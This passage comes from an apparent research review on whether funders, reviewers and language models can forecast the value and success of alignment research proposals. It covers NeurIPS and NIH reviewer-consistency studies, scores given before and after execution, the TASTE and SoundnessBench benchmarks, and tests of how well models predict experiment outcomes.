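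Forecasters also see few outcomes, and see them late. The senior analyst at the inventors' programme worked there from 1981 to 2000, but the programme learned what happened to past ideas mainly from newspaper clippings and first received proper data in 1997. An alignment researcher who finishes two projects a year would need ten years to collect 20 outcomes. Suppose she gives each project a 70% chance of success and 11 succeed. She may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer successes about one time in nine.

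Vague definitions of success make this problem worse. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy. One forecast in Prieto's review gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. The person scoring such a forecast has a lot of freedom and can easily remember a disappointing project as a partial success. Project A's "working method" is also vague. It could mean a method that beats a benchmark, one that another team can reproduce, or one that a laboratory adopts, and the chances of these could be very different.

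### How much carries over to alignment research?

There is little direct evidence from alignment research. Wen and colleagues underestimated their AI agents, but they did not report their expectations as probabilities. FutureSearch's forecasts for AI safety proposals have not yet been tested. The record Prieto analyzes includes AI safety grants, but Prieto does not report their results separately, so we can't tell whether they are harder to predict than other grants.

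The NeurIPS survey is probably the best guide to how alignment researchers who do machine learning would forecast their own success. It may understate how hard it is to predict a new project's success, though, because the authors had already finished the work and knew their results. Acceptance is also a poor measure of a project's value, since a conference can accept a paper that nobody uses and reject one that changes how a laboratory monitors its models.

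The cancer study is less useful to alignment funders because the experts were judging whether published positive results would hold up, and someone proposing a new experiment usually has no such result to overrate. The study is most relevant to a funder deciding whether to build on a published alignment method. In that case, it is a reason to pay for a replication first and to be wary of specialists who are sure the replication will succeed.

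DellaVigna and Pope's behavioural experiments may be close to alignment work that compares small changes to a training method. Their versions differed by about a paragraph of instructions and were measured on a common scale, and forecasters had three known results to work from. A team choosing among 15 small training changes, all tested on the same model, could reasonably average several people's forecasts. A funder comparing an interpretability project with a theory of agency has no common scale or known results to work from.

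Industrial projects match that funder's situation better, because people had to estimate their chances before the work began. But these projects aimed at a specified product, and many alignment projects lack such a clear target. Meadows and Marquis cite a study of 26 military programmes in which costs came to 1.4 times the estimate for small technological advances and 3.4 times for large ones. If this also holds for alignment, the most novel proposals will tend to have the least reliable budgets.

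These forecasts were about whether an event would happen or how large a measured effect would be, so their accuracy doesn't show whether people can judge how much a success would be worth. For example, scoring the 30% chance of success given to project A would not reveal a mistake in the 100 units of value assigned to that success.

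## Do reviewers agree about proposals, and do their scores hold up after execution?

Funders usually ask reviewers for one score that combines a project's chance of success and its value, rather than a separate estimate of each. This score can mislead a funder if another reviewer would have scored the same proposal very differently, or if reviewers agree but their scores have little to do with what the work later achieves. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would make the same bad decisions because both pick papers by counting references. Disagreement is still a problem, because reviewers who disagree can't all be right. Nearly all the evidence on both questions comes from outside alignment research.

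### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference and sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The 26% rate understates their inconsistency because both committees rejected most papers. The second committee accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted.

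*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. They were about as consistent as in 2014, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. The researchers also worked out how the results would have changed if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers.

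| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure for random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (only those chosen for talks or spotlights) | 89% | 97% |
| 16% | 63% | 84% |
| 23% (actual) | 51% | 77% |
| 34% | 43% | 66% |

Many grant programmes are more selective than NeurIPS. UK AISI, for example, funded about 7% of the applications in its first round. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the scores of two independent AISI panels would have a correlation of 0.59, as the final scores at NeurIPS did. A second panel would then have replaced about two thirds of the 60 funded projects. AISI's assessors may have been more consistent, since they read full proposals from a shortlist, but nobody seems to have tested this.

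The NeurIPS committees beat chance by about a third on both rejected and accepted papers. The other committee would have accepted 15% of the rejected papers and rejected 51% of the accepted ones, compared with 23% and 77% if decisions were random. The difference between 15% and 51% therefore doesn't show that reviewers can recognise bad papers but not good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern for grants. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This may also be partly because most applications fell below the funding threshold.

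### Why reviewers disagree

Some reviewers are harsher than others, and a conference can correct for that. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + harshness or leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Removing the second part therefore helps only a little, and about half of the remaining variation is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

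Averaging several reviewers reduces the effect of these personal opinions. If the scores of two individual reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two panels of *n* reviewers should have a correlation of

R = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the average scores of two three-reviewer panels should correlate at 0.75. The 2014 committees' scores correlated at only 0.55, which implies that *r* is about 0.29. The gap is possibly because reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper, which would make their scores more alike than independent scores.

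Grant reviewers seem to agree only weakly. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier estimates of the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which range from 0.17 to 0.37. At those values, a funder would need to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The paper's own analysis covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3% of the disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms, but expect them to help only a little.

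The most pessimistic result comes from a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer scored consistently, but that one reviewer might give a much worse score than another for the same number of weaknesses.

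Those 25 applications were unusually hard to tell apart. NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers couldn't rank good proposals, but they might still have been able to separate good proposals from bad ones. In a later experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreement was still low.

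One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among experts who independently scored proposals for European Union research grants. This may be partly because the proposals generally got high scores. Two reviewers who give every proposal between 90 and 95 out of 100 are never more than five points apart, but they could still rank the proposals in opposite orders. Alignment looks more like the NIH case so far, since AI safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed on only 53% of their preferences between proposals before discussing them.

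### Do better scores predict more output?

The largest test of whether scores predict results covers 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it against others from the same review group, with 0 as the best. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These figures control for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so the reviewers apparently noticed something about the proposals that a CV would not show.

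*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion about the scores. It included only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

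The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Even among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, a score one percentile point better went with about 10 more citations on average, so a ten-point improvement went with nearly 100, which is a lot when the average grant in the full data had 291. But citations varied so much between grants that the scores hardly help to predict the citations of any one grant. A funder would probably gain a good deal by replacing a thousand grants with a thousand better-scored ones, but would learn almost nothing from the scores when choosing between two strong proposals.

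Reviewers of finished papers can judge real results, but their scores also predict citations only weakly. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Among accepted papers, a separate score for potential impact had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25, perhaps because they felt surer about clearly written papers. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

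Citations, like acceptance at a conference, are a poor measure of value. These studies show how well reviewers predict academic attention, and reviewers could be better or worse at predicting usefulness.

### What the rejected projects would have shown

Both NIH analyses include only funded grants. Comparing funded with unfunded applicants would exaggerate the reviewers' skill, because the money itself helps people publish. But leaving out the rejected applications introduces other errors.

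The main problem is that the projects that went ahead were too alike to rank well, which also affected the industrial laboratories' records. Suppose the correlation between scores and results would be 0.5 if a funder paid for every proposal. If it pays for only the top 11%, the correlation among those projects falls to about 0.23, even though the reviewers are just as good. Selection this strict is realistic. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covered 2,063 applications to an American biology institute but could examine citations for only the 227 that were funded. Both NIH analyses therefore probably underestimate how well reviewers separate the best applications from the worst. The problem is greater for Fang and colleagues, who narrowed the range of scores further to test how well scores work near the funding line.

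Funders also sometimes overrule the scores. Fang and colleagues cite a government report that 13% of these NIH grants in 2003–2007 had scores worse than the usual cutoff. If staff funded those applications because they saw something the reviewers had missed, the badly scored grants in the data are better than badly scored applications in general, and scores look less informative than they are. But grants that missed the cutoff also often received smaller budgets, which could make them less productive and make scores look more informative than they are.

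To correct for all this, a funder would have to fund some projects regardless of their scores, for example by choosing them at random. Studying its successful applicants more carefully wouldn't be enough. Fang and colleagues suggest a lottery among the top 20% of applications, mainly to save reviewers' time, but the lottery would also produce much better evidence about the reviewers.

### The same ideas before and after execution

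Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided the problem by having people carry out ideas regardless of their scores. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts scored research proposals written by other experts or by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, and they covered seven topics, including bias, factuality and safety.

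The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

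| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. There is strong evidence that the AI's ideas fell further on every measure, but weaker evidence that they ended up worse. If each review counts separately, the human ideas' final scores were significantly better on everything except novelty. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent, and if each project counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant.

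Changes to the ideas explain little of the drop. Human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas needed 3.1, and reviewers thought both groups of papers were about equally faithful to the original plans. The AI was worse at proposing affordable experiments. In six projects, it had planned for people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving these projects out did not change the conclusions.

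Reviewers had much more information after execution. Before it, many assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that a proposal's merit was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, almost all considered how well the method had performed, and one gave a low score because a method barely improved on a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics, high computing costs and methods that might not work elsewhere, almost none of which had come up before. In terms of project A, the reviewers who scored proposals before execution often counted the 100 units that a success would be worth but left out the 30% chance of success.

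Scores given before execution barely predicted scores given after it, and this finding matters more to a funder. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended, if anything, to get lower excitement scores afterwards. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few projects, and both overall results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Disagreement between reviewers also makes any real relationship look weaker. If both sets of scores were as noisy as those at NeurIPS, the correlation would be only about 0.6 even if good ideas always became good projects.

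The experiment is closer to alignment research than the NIH studies, and six of the projects were about safety. But prompting experiments are cheap and quick, and reviewers might do better with ideas that have a stronger theoretical basis. The final scores were also opinions about a four-page paper, and nobody has yet measured whether other people found the work useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer models may show a smaller gap between human and AI ideas, but that would not make it easier for people to judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

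### How many times more valuable?

Reviewers' scores are hard to use to calculate value per unit of resource, because a proposal with a score of 8 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one with a 4. An alternative is to ask people how many times more valuable one piece of research is than another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

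The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. The most valuable work was about 100,000 times as valuable as the least valuable in one researcher's estimates, and about 4 trillion times in another's. The researchers were also inconsistent individually. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly.

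Part of the spread comes from what participants were asked to compare. A forum comment and a classic paper are much further apart in value than two serious grant proposals would be, and some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* had the same difficulty with a question about improving the US government's competence on AI risk by 5%. He thought any clarification would "wildly swing" his answer.

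Sempere's second exercise is closer to a real funding decision. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers estimated how much difference nine grants had made, four years after Open Philanthropy awarded them. Most participants used two methods, comparing pairs of grants in an app and building a tree of comparisons around reference grants. In 19 of 45 cases, a participant's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. Each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If they had, at most 20% of the pairs of ranges should have failed to overlap, so the participants were far too sure of their estimates.

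They then discussed the grants for an hour, after which their estimates mostly agreed. Many thought a single grant accounted for most of the total value. One participant attributed 71% of it to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. They still disagreed about whether some of the other grants had done harm.

Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, because participants might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. The NIH research also gives reason for caution, since earlier work by Pier's group, as Biocompare describes it, found that discussion amplified disagreements between groups of reviewers. A funder who heard from only one panel after its discussion would see a consensus without knowing that another panel had reached a different one. Sempere suggests having a separate group make its own estimates, which would be a simple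 way to check whether the consensus depends on the panel.

For important decisions, he prefers explicit models of how a grant leads to impact, because other people can check them. For example, in his own quick model of the Oxford grant, he estimates that the group reduced existential risk by 0.081%, but the inputs he lists multiply to 0.16%, apparently because he counted a 50% probability twice.

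Agreement on how projects rank is enough to choose between them if they all need the same resources. If project A needs four times as many GPU-hours as project B, a laboratory short of compute should prefer A only if it is worth more than four times as much. Six reviewers could all agree that A is the better project but split evenly on which to run, because three of them think it is worth less than four times as much as B.

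## Can language models judge alignment research proposals?

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about proposals. A language model could score all of a funder's applications within hours, so it might be useful even if its judgments were only about as good as a reviewer's. The most direct test of how well models judge alignment proposals is TASTE, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, which Baig and colleagues at Anthropic and its Fellows Program published in August 2026. It measures how often a model prefers the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers.

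### How often researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for four-month fellowship projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of filtering, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

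Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical model-written idea) to 5 (the standard of a full-time alignment researcher). Four researchers scored the proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. The two pairs had not discussed the proposals with each other. The table shows how often researchers preferred the same proposal when choosing between two that answered the same question, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

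| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only in the roughly one-fifth of comparisons where researchers were strongly confident afterwards. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversation itself seems to have helped, perhaps by making people notice when they had little basis for an opinion. However, the 68% figure is based on only about 60 comparisons.

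Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 of the researchers' disagreements by cause, based on transcripts. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More reading time might prevent many of these, but it would probably do less for the two largest groups, which were different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%), and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%). A funder could reduce disagreement about weights by setting them in advance.

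### Where the 77% human score comes from

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. They then removed pairs until no proposal appeared more than ten times, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

They estimated human accuracy by checking these answers against the scores of researchers in the other discussion pair. Most of the 92 proposal pairs combine proposals for different questions, so often no single researcher in the other discussion pair had scored both. In those cases, they compared one randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal. The scores showed no clear preference in seven proposal pairs and matched the right answer 77% of the time in the other 85.

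The 77% therefore approximates how often a funder would get the right answer by giving each proposal to a different reviewer and choosing the higher score. Baig and colleagues think it slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% also depends on which pairs the team removed. Other choices would have given between 70% and 82%, and agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals.

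Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 right answers, so a model could do badly mainly by disagreeing with them.

### How well the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same scoring instructions that the researchers received. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. The average was 52%. Some of the strongest models on other tasks scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 with 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 48%.

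With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the order of the models means little. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60%, the same as Fable 5.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's performance wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test where it was shown one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the most common proposals, only eight points below the human estimate for those pairs. But all these results use the same proposals and right answers, so they are not independent confirmation.

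The order of the two proposals affected many models' judgments. When Baig and colleagues swapped the proposals, the probabilities given by Qwen3.7-Max, the most affected model, changed by 25 points on average. Much of this was random, since the model's answers changed by 16 points when it saw the proposals again in the same order. The reported scores average over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

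The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that this should not affect the score. But when both proposals answered the same question, a classifier labeled 42% of the models' explanations as depending mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions but only 31% of those with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though Fable 5 still reached only 47%.

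There were only 18 same-question pairs, so these figures are very uncertain. They still matter to funders because applicants usually respond to the same call for proposals. A funder could leave the text of the call out of the model's instructions and check each proposal's relevance separately.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but barely correlated with the models' own. A funder might therefore learn more by asking a model which proposal is more novel than which is better, although this needs testing on more proposals.

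### Objections to the comparison

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by about four minutes of discussion per proposal. A funder would hope for a more careful review. Baig and colleagues think hurried human review is part of the reason some model-written proposals seem as good as human ones. In December 2025, they secretly entered two model-written proposals in the selection round for the Fellows Program. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, but nobody noticed that a model had written them.

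Unlike the models, the researchers also got to discuss the proposals with a colleague, which probably accounts for much of their advantage. When strongly confident researchers scored proposals for different questions at least two points apart, other researchers agreed with them only 59% of the time before discussion, but 79% after. The 59% covers a different set of pairs from the final test, so it isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%, but it suggests that one researcher with six minutes per proposal may not be much better than the best model.

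Choosing pairs that a researcher felt sure about makes the test easier than a funder's real task, so 77% and 60% probably both overstate accuracy on ordinary pairs. This was hard to avoid, because there is no right answer to score a model against when experts disagree. Most of the proposals were also weak, and only 14% of the researchers' scores were a 4 or 5. A funder more often has to choose between several good proposals, which is the task reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health did worst on.

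The most basic objection to TASTE is that its right answers are researchers' preferences about projects nobody has carried out. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers' scores for an idea barely predicted the scores for the finished project. A model that got 100% on TASTE would reproduce a few researchers' judgments, including their mistakes, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right.

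### Reviewers' scores as the right answer

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judgments of finished work instead in *SoundnessBench*. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and kept only those whose reviewers agreed that the methods were sound or agreed that they were unsound. A model then reconstructed each paper's original proposal without the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

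The 12 models that Ho and colleagues tested approved most proposals, on average 92% of the sound ones and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The gap between the two approval rates was 18 points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones, so the strict instructions made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

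Suppose a funder has 800 applications, of which 240 are sound. With the ordinary instructions, an average model would keep 220 sound applications and 414 unsound ones, saving reviewers little work. With the strict instructions, it would keep 87 sound and 111 unsound, saving a lot of work but rejecting most of the sound applications.

A few models did better than this. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 approved 75% of the sound proposals and 35% of the unsound ones. But with the strict instructions it rejected every proposal, so a funder should first test the exact wording of its instructions on old applications. GPT-5.4 was also good at spotting gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments in 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws.

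The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, including results the models weren't given. To check how much this mattered, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The published percentages imply that the researchers approved 58% of the proposals whose papers ICLR reviewers had found sound, and 8% of the others. On average, the models approved 84% of the first group and 65% of the second. The researchers were rather strict, but they distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones much better than the average model did. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study did not include Fable 5 or other models from the summer of 2026.

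Soundness is also only part of a project's value. A perfectly designed experiment can answer a question that nobody needs answered.

### Citations and later publications as the right answer

Language models have trouble predicting citations, which are easy to collect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they would gain citations, all three did about equally badly. Nobody gave human experts the same task, so it's unclear whether they would have done better.

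*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ideas with the papers that researchers went on to publish. This tests what models propose, not how well they judge proposals. Six models read literature published through 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals matched the ideas in 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. They often addressed the same problem as a human paper but rarely used the same method.

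Matching what people publish is a poor measure of quality, though. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers who did not know which documents came from models gave it the lowest ratings. On a 100-point scale, they rated the models' proposals only 4 points below the human papers for presentation but 20 points below for expected success. A funder who receives many model-written proposals should therefore give little weight to how well they read.

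In another test, closer to alignment, models see only the main finding of a safety paper and propose the remaining experiments. In a trial with four papers and up to 64 guesses per model, the models together found all eight hidden results in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher developing a similar test objected that four papers were too few, and that models are hard to grade when a paper could reasonably have gone in many directions. A good experiment is marked wrong if the original researchers didn't run it.

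The most encouraging results come from models trained on past decisions by journals. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to their research question and theory, then tested how well models could identify which of four tiers of journal had published each one. In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. A majority vote among journal editors and editorial board members got 42%. A small model the team trained on 4,479 other articles got 59%. Across eight social sciences, the best trained model for each field scored between 55% and 86%.

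The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident, so a funder could use the confident judgments and send the rest to people. But the editors, unlike the models, had not studied thousands of labelled examples first. A journal's tier also partly reflects the topics and styles that its editors like, so training can teach a model those preferences as easily as quality.

Alignment has no established journal ranking to train a model on. A funder could use its own decisions instead, but UK AISI's first round would provide only about 800 examples. Those examples would also only show which proposals the assessors liked, since there has been little time to see which projects worked.

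### What happened when funders tried it

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. They again treated the scores from expert reviewers as the right answers. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions. Its average scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores.

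The model's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. It was almost as good as a second reviewer at predicting the first reviewer's scores, but mainly because the reviewers agreed so little. It was much worse than a second member of the funding panel at predicting a member's scores, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. The members had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which may partly explain why they agreed more.

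Confidentiality rules limited Thelwall and colleagues to models they could run offline, and they had only two sections of each application. A stronger model with the full text might do better, but more text doesn't always help. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested Gemma on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with expert scores when it was given only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it was given the full applications. With so few applications, the difference could be due to chance.

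Some funders would have to change their rules before they could use a model. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a growing asymmetry in which applicants may use generative AI to plan and edit their proposals, but reviewers may not use it to assess them. Reviewers could stay in charge if a model prepared a draft for them. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that checks an application against 228 detailed points and links its judgments to evidence, so an expert can reject a claim or change a score.

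The funder La Caixa already uses language models to filter applications. It sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick review, and rejects an application at this stage only if the model and both experts consider it weak. Suppose the model wrongly flags 64% of good proposals, as the average model did under the strict instructions in SoundnessBench, and each expert wrongly considers 30% of them weak. If these mistakes are independent, La Caixa would lose 0.64 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 6%, of the good proposals. The true loss would probably be higher, because a proposal that looks weak to one reader often looks weak to another.

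A model that rejects proposals by itself can do much more damage. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) reports a test in which a language model screened proposals for a national funding programme and excluded more than half of those the committee selected. Reviewers can still reject a bad proposal that a model lets through, but they never see a good one that it excludes.

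No alignment funder seems to have published a similar test. A funder could start by running a model on a past round of applications and counting how many of the funded projects the model would have rejected. This would show whether the model agrees with the funder's assessors, but not whether either chose the most valuable projects.

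## Can language models predict the result of an experiment?

Most tests of language models' judgment compare it with an opinion, such as a reviewer's score. An experiment's result is a better standard because it doesn't depend on who reviewed the proposal. Some researchers ask models which of two ideas will do better, and others ask them to predict a number, such as how much a change will raise a benchmark score.

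Predicting the size of a change in score is much more useful for estimating value than predicting which of two ideas will do better. A ranking doesn't show whether the better idea is good enough to justify any extra GPU-hours it needs. A model that only ranks ideas would also pick one when both made the score worse.

### Choosing between published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of the first kind from conference papers on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted pairs of competing methods and their results from each paper, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The results for both methods in a pair came from the same paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions. Each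 pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them.

Claude then described each method without its results. Papers often describe older methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so Claude took its descriptions of older methods from the papers that introduced them. Students corrected the test pairs, and over four rounds of checks the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 pairs for testing, with another 6,000 for training.

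Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 pairs and combined it with an agent that searched for related papers and summarised them in full. They also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language processing, including alignment. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and each group's answer was the majority vote of its five members.

| Test | Pairs | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | Comparison |
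|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas, all fields | 1,585 | 77% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without training |
| Published ideas in language processing | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for the experts |
| Unpublished ideas for prompting models | 33 | 63.6% | None |

The experts showed little sign of doing better than guessing. They agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also estimated a best case for people by keeping only the most accurate expert on each topic. This gave 60% accuracy, while the best of five coin-tossers on nine pairs would typically get 69%. The trained model got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

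The untrained models probably beat random guessing by more than Wen and colleagues suggest. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and was marked right only if it picked the better idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would have a 25% chance of being marked right. If GPT-4.1 picked the same idea both times on 80% of pairs, for example, its score of 52% would mean that it was right on 65% of those pairs. The scoring was stricter for the models than for the experts, who saw each pair once and would have scored 50% by guessing.

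Training could have taught the model to favour superficial features instead of good ideas. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such features, including how mathematical or specialised an idea was. On average, the model was right on 81% of the pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% of those where the winning idea had less. The model may rely slightly on such features, but no single one explains its accuracy. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

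### Small models trained on leaderboards

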